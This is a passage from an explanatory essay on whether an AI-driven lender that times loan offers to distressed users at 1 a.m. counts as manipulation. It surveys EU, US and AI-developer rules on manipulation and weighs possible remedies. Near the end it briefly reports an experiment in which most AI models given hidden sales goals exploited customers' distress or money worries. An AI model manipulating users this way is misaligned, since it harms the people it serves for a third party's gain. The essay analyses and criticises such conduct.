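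Even when a person's approval is informed and independent, it may cover only the result and not the method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the hypothetical example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into staying away. The friend may have done the right thing overall, but it would have been better to help her without manipulation if possible. The woman could be grateful for the outcome and still resent the method.

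So later approval is good evidence that an influence did little harm, but someone may still have manipulated her. Regret doesn't prove manipulation, since people regret many purchases from honest sellers.

Permission given in advance counts for more than gratitude afterward. Carroll and colleagues point out that someone who asks a recommender system to get her to learn more mathematics has agreed to the influence as well as its result. The patient did much the same when she installed the reminder app. If the lender believes its customers will be grateful for loan offers sent when they are upset, it can ask them beforehand, while they are calm, whether they want such offers.

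## What the law and the developers' own rules forbid

Philosophers disagree about whether the 1 a.m. loan offer is manipulation, but the lender also needs to know whether it is legal. Suppose the app operates in the European Union, which has the most specific law on the subject, and offers the user €300. As before, the software has detected that she is upset, and the offer doesn't include the reason for its timing.

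### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. A company breaks it only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. The company sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique aims to distort someone's behaviour materially, or has that effect. It must appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision, and so lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made.
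4. That decision causes significant harm to her or to other people, or is reasonably likely to.

The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission argues that authorities should read the ban narrowly because the fines are so high. The guidelines don't bind the courts.

The lender's bandit algorithm easily meets the first condition. For the second, "purposefully manipulative" describes the offer much better than "subliminal" or "deceptive". The user can see the offer, so it isn't subliminal in the usual sense, and its terms are true, so it isn't obviously deceptive. The Commission uses "purposefully manipulative" for techniques that undermine free choice, typically by exploiting biases, psychological weaknesses or the situation someone is in. One of its examples, very close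 to the loan, is a system that secretly infers shoppers' emotions and offers them products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy.

The optimiser can meet this condition too, even though nobody planned for it to find the same timing. According to the Commission, the ban covers systems that learn manipulative techniques in training, whatever the company intended. There is an exception for incidental manipulation if the company took precautions against harm. A lender that set its software to maximise accepted loans and never checked who was accepting them could hardly rely on that exception.

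The legal effect of an honest label is less clear. The ban extends to influences that people notice but can't resist, which might include the labelled loan. But the Commission treats openness as a mark of lawful persuasion, so a court could rule either way.

The third condition is harder to prove. Suppose again that 6% of upset users accept the loan at 1 a.m. and 4% accept it at 10 a.m. These figures would show that the hour changes decisions, but not that it impairs anyone's ability to make them. Some of the extra borrowers may have been thinking about a bill at 1 a.m. that they would have found another way to pay by morning. The Commission says the impairment must be substantial, so a minor influence isn't enough. But it thinks that to make an informed decision, people need to understand how the system may affect their behaviour, and this borrower doesn't. The Commission also lets authorities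 consider the effect on a particular person, instead of an average one, when the manipulation is highly personalised.

### How much harm is significant?

Significant harm is probably the hardest element to prove. The Act doesn't define it, but the Commission suggests looking at how severe and lasting the harm is, whether it builds up, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

A €300 loan at 20% a year, repaid after three months, costs about €15 in interest. EU law gives borrowers 14 days to withdraw from most consumer loans if they repay the money and the interest so far. One such loan is unlikely to count as significant harm, but a series of them might if each is offered on a bad night to someone still repaying the last.

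An authority would also have to link the harm to the technique. Suppose the lender makes the 1 a.m. offer to 10,000 upset users, 600 of them accept, and one in ten of those borrowers, or 60 people, ends up in serious debt. If 400 of the 600 would have borrowed at 10 a.m. anyway, the timing accounts for only about 20 of the 60. The authority doesn't have to identify those 20, because a plausible causal link is enough. But to show that the timing caused any of the debt, it would need to know what happens when similar people get the offer in the morning, and only the lender can run that comparison.

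The film company faces much less legal risk. A £9.99 subscription is very unlikely to cause significant harm, so the AI Act would not prohibit the Thursday-night offer even if everyone agreed that it was manipulative.

### The listed vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The ban also requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but the authority doesn't have to show that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired.

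Distress isn't on the list, and the Commission says that states anyone may experience, such as loneliness, don't count as a specific social or economic situation. Exploiting those states may still break Article 5(1)(a). Temporary unemployment and over-indebtedness can count as such a situation. One of the Commission's examples is an algorithm that aims adverts for predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes who are in a dire financial situation.

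The lender's legal position may therefore depend on which signal its algorithm uses. Article 5(1)(b) does not cover picking people who type as if they are upset, but it may cover picking people whose bank records show that they are already over-indebted. The Commission excludes loose indicators of wealth, such as the model of someone's phone. An algorithm that combines hundreds of signals could pick people for being upset and for being over-indebted without anyone at the company knowing.

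### Enforcement so far

The EU has since added to Article 5 a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

National enforcement has been slow to start. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission their contact point for market supervision, though the deadline was August 2025. The article also describes a duty, in force since August 2026, for shops to put up a notice telling customers if cameras read their emotions to target adverts.

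That duty covers systems that infer emotions from biometric data, which includes the rhythm of someone's typing but not the meaning of their words. If the lender infers emotions from typing rhythm, it has to tell users so. It doesn't have to tell them that it used those emotions to time the 1 a.m. offer, which is the information that might help them resist.

### Laws that cover smaller harms

Three other European laws, one of them still a proposal, don't require significant harm.

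| Law | Whom it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Any business dealing with consumers | In force |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks | In force |
| Digital Fairness Act | Any business dealing with consumers | Proposed on 11 November 2026 |

Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a practice need only be likely to lead the average consumer to a decision she would not otherwise have made. Even accurate information can break the rules if its presentation misleads. Knowingly exploiting a misfortune serious enough to impair someone's judgement also counts as a sign of an aggressive practice. This fits the loan fairly well if the user has just been bereaved, but much less well if she has had a bad day at work. The requirement of knowledge also helps the optimiser's owner,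 who may not know that the borrowers are upset.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate people, but *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains two large gaps in the ban. The ban applies only to online platforms, so it doesn't cover a lender's own app. It also excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or EU data protection law already covers.

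The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces to every business with a website or app, and the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases. It would also ban ten deceptive designs outright. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision among them. The ban on repeated attempts could stop the lender from answering every refusal with another offer the next night. *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (The Brussels Times, 2026) also lists false claims that a product has almost sold out. A ban on false claims like these would not cover "33p a day", which is true.

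The proposal does less about timing than it could have. When the Commission consulted the public in July 2025, its list of problems included adverts that exploit "personal problems, financial challenges or negative mental states", according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025). The loan fits that description almost exactly. The Commission's impact assessment then favoured a ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities. But the proposal's article on personalised advertising leaves out that ban, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out, and covers only minors and the use of especially sensitive data, such as health records.

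The general part of the proposal may still help. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome its recognition that people can be vulnerable because of their circumstances, not only their age or a disability. But the circumstances must be serious enough to impair the person's judgement. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that money worries, exhaustion and loneliness can change how someone responds to commercial pressure. A woman who slept five hours and has no money until Friday is vulnerable in that sense, but she probably wouldn't meet the proposal's test.

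The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text, and the rules would apply only a year after it became law. Separate EU rules on consumer credit, which apply from November 2026, require lenders to tell people when automated processing of their data has produced a personalised offer. Lenders would again not have to explain why they made the offer at a particular hour.

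### The United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 5. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mostly on a general ban on deceptive and unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- It causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
- Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

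The first condition is easier to meet than the AI Act's, because the FTC has long held that a small harm to many people can be substantial. The second is harder to meet, because the lender would argue that the user could have closed the app. The FTC could reply that she had no way to guard against a sales technique she didn't know about, but that would stretch a test designed for more obvious obstacles.

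Amazon's $2.5 billion settlement in September 2025 involved obstacles of that kind. The FTC had accused the company of signing people up for Prime without their clear consent and making it hard to cancel. Amazon did not admit wrongdoing, but it agreed to give customers a clear button for declining Prime, which it can no longer label "No, I don't want Free Shipping". The settlement therefore regulates framing. The FTC could prove its case with screenshots and internal documents because Amazon showed everyone much the same screens, whereas a screenshot of the loan offer would show only an ordinary loan offer.

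For loans, the closest American rule is probably a 2010 law that bans "abusive" financial practices, including taking unreasonable advantage of someone's inability to protect her own interests. The law does not require the harm to be substantial. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau enforces it, and in 2025 the Trump administration tried to dismiss most of the bureau's staff.

Two recent state laws cover related practices. Since November 2025, New York has required many businesses that set individual prices from personal data to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." A law like this wouldn't affect the film company if it charged everyone £9.99 and varied only the wording. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking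 to a machine and should take a break. It sets the timing of these reminders but doesn't cover when a business may make an offer.

### What developers forbid

The leading AI developers publish two kinds of rules that bear on manipulation. One kind, the safety framework, deals with catastrophes. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe, large-scale harm as the likely result. If a lender used a model to ruin a few hundred people, the harm would be far too small in scale to meet this threshold.

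OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risks, and in 2024 the company rated GPT-4o a medium risk for it. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion from the list and focuses on harms such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Focusing on severe harms is reasonable in a document about catastrophes, but it means that no threshold in the framework would delay a model for being too good at persuading people to buy things.

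The second kind of rule covers everyday use and is much more relevant to the loan. OpenAI's usage policies forbid customers from using its services to manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. Anthropic's guidelines bar Claude from manipulating users against their interests, for example through false urgency or by exploiting their emotions, even if the business deploying it asks for this.

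Such rules work only if the models follow them. In the experiment with hidden sales goals described earlier, most models used the customer's distress or money worries to push the goal. The lender also doesn't need a language model. Its bandit algorithm chooses the hour, and an employee can write the two sentences of the offer, so no AI developer's policy would apply.

### Which remedies would reach the loan?

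Lawmakers often turn to labels because they are the easiest remedy. The experiments described earlier suggest that a general label does little, but that explaining the specific technique can help a lot. A useful labeling law would therefore have to require a statement such as "we chose this hour because you seem upset", and lenders would presumably stop timing offers that way rather than disclose it.

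Another proposal would separate advice from selling by barring businesses from giving a sales goal to the model that recommends products. OpenAI says it already keeps adverts apart from ChatGPT's answers. Most of the steering in the bookshop experiment came from telling the chatbot to persuade, so banning such instructions could remove much of it. The ban wouldn't affect the loan offer, which is openly a sales message and involves no advice.

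Outside audits would address the lack of evidence. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their design and pay for independent audits, but a lender is far too small to qualify. With users' consent, an auditor with access to the lender's system could randomly send some offers at 1 a.m. and others at 10 a.m., then track what happened to the borrowers. A few thousand upset users would be enough to show whether the hour changes how many people accept, but measuring serious debt among the extra borrowers would take far more users.

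DSA Observatory (2026) proposes changing the legal standard instead, so that exploiting "digital vulnerability" would breach the professional care that businesses owe consumers. This could work well against the optimiser, because the authority could ask whether a careful lender would have checked who was accepting loans at 1 a.m., and wouldn't have to prove that anyone knew.

The most direct remedy is to ban certain signals, for example by forbidding lenders to infer distress. Software can get around such a ban even if nobody intends it to. If upset people tend to open a lender's app several times after midnight, an algorithm can learn to send offers after the third visit without ever estimating anyone's mood. The ban would have to cover the pattern of offers as well as the data, and checking that pattern requires an audit.

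The Digital Fairness Act mostly requires companies to let users turn off addictive features such as autoplay. Domínguez de Olazábal would rather have these features off by default. The Commission considered this but rejected it, partly because it could disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal fears that companies will make the controls so tiresome that people blame the law, as happened with cookie banners. Under a similar default for lending, lenders could time offers by mood only for customers who had asked for it in advance, and probably few would ask.

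### Would broad rules also stop useful tailoring?

*The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025) reports that Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission that existing law already covers these harms. Retailers' associations, in a statement carried by EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), want lawmakers to focus on enforcement and genuine gaps without adding burdens for businesses that comply. Domínguez de Olazábal partly agrees about the existing law. She says it often forbids deceptive design, but such design has still spread because regulators have had to prove unfairness through complicated assessments.

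A better objection from supporters of tailored help is that the same data and methods also help people. A bank can't send an overdraft warning if it isn't allowed to infer money trouble, and an app can't hold back its adverts until the morning if it isn't allowed to detect that a user is distressed.

The AI Act mostly avoids this problem. The Commission's examples of lawful systems include one that detects tired drivers and tells them to rest, and a bank's system that uses a customer's financial situation to protect her. Both are lawful because they help people instead of exploiting their weaknesses. Another example, a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, is lawful because it is unlikely to cause significant harm. For the same reason, the ban doesn't cover the film company, and probably doesn't cover the lender if it makes only one loan to each person. Lowering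 the harm threshold would ban more manipulation, but it would also leave the chatbot's makers less sure that their system is lawful.

A rule about how companies may use a signal would be more precise than a rule about whether they may collect it. Lawmakers could allow a lender to use signs of distress to delay an offer or give a warning, but not to send an offer. Such a rule is harder to apply when the sale itself might help, as with a cheap loan offered to someone who is upset because her rent is due tomorrow.

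Lawmakers could delay when these loans become binding, without restricting the lender's use of data. A borrower could apply at 1 a.m., but the loan would become binding only if she confirmed it after 9 a.m. Nobody would have to prove what the lender knew or how upset she was. The delay would do little for someone whose distress lasts for weeks, and it would make someone with an emergency wait eight hours. But if an offer works only because of the hour, most of the extra borrowers it attracts would have a chance to change their minds.
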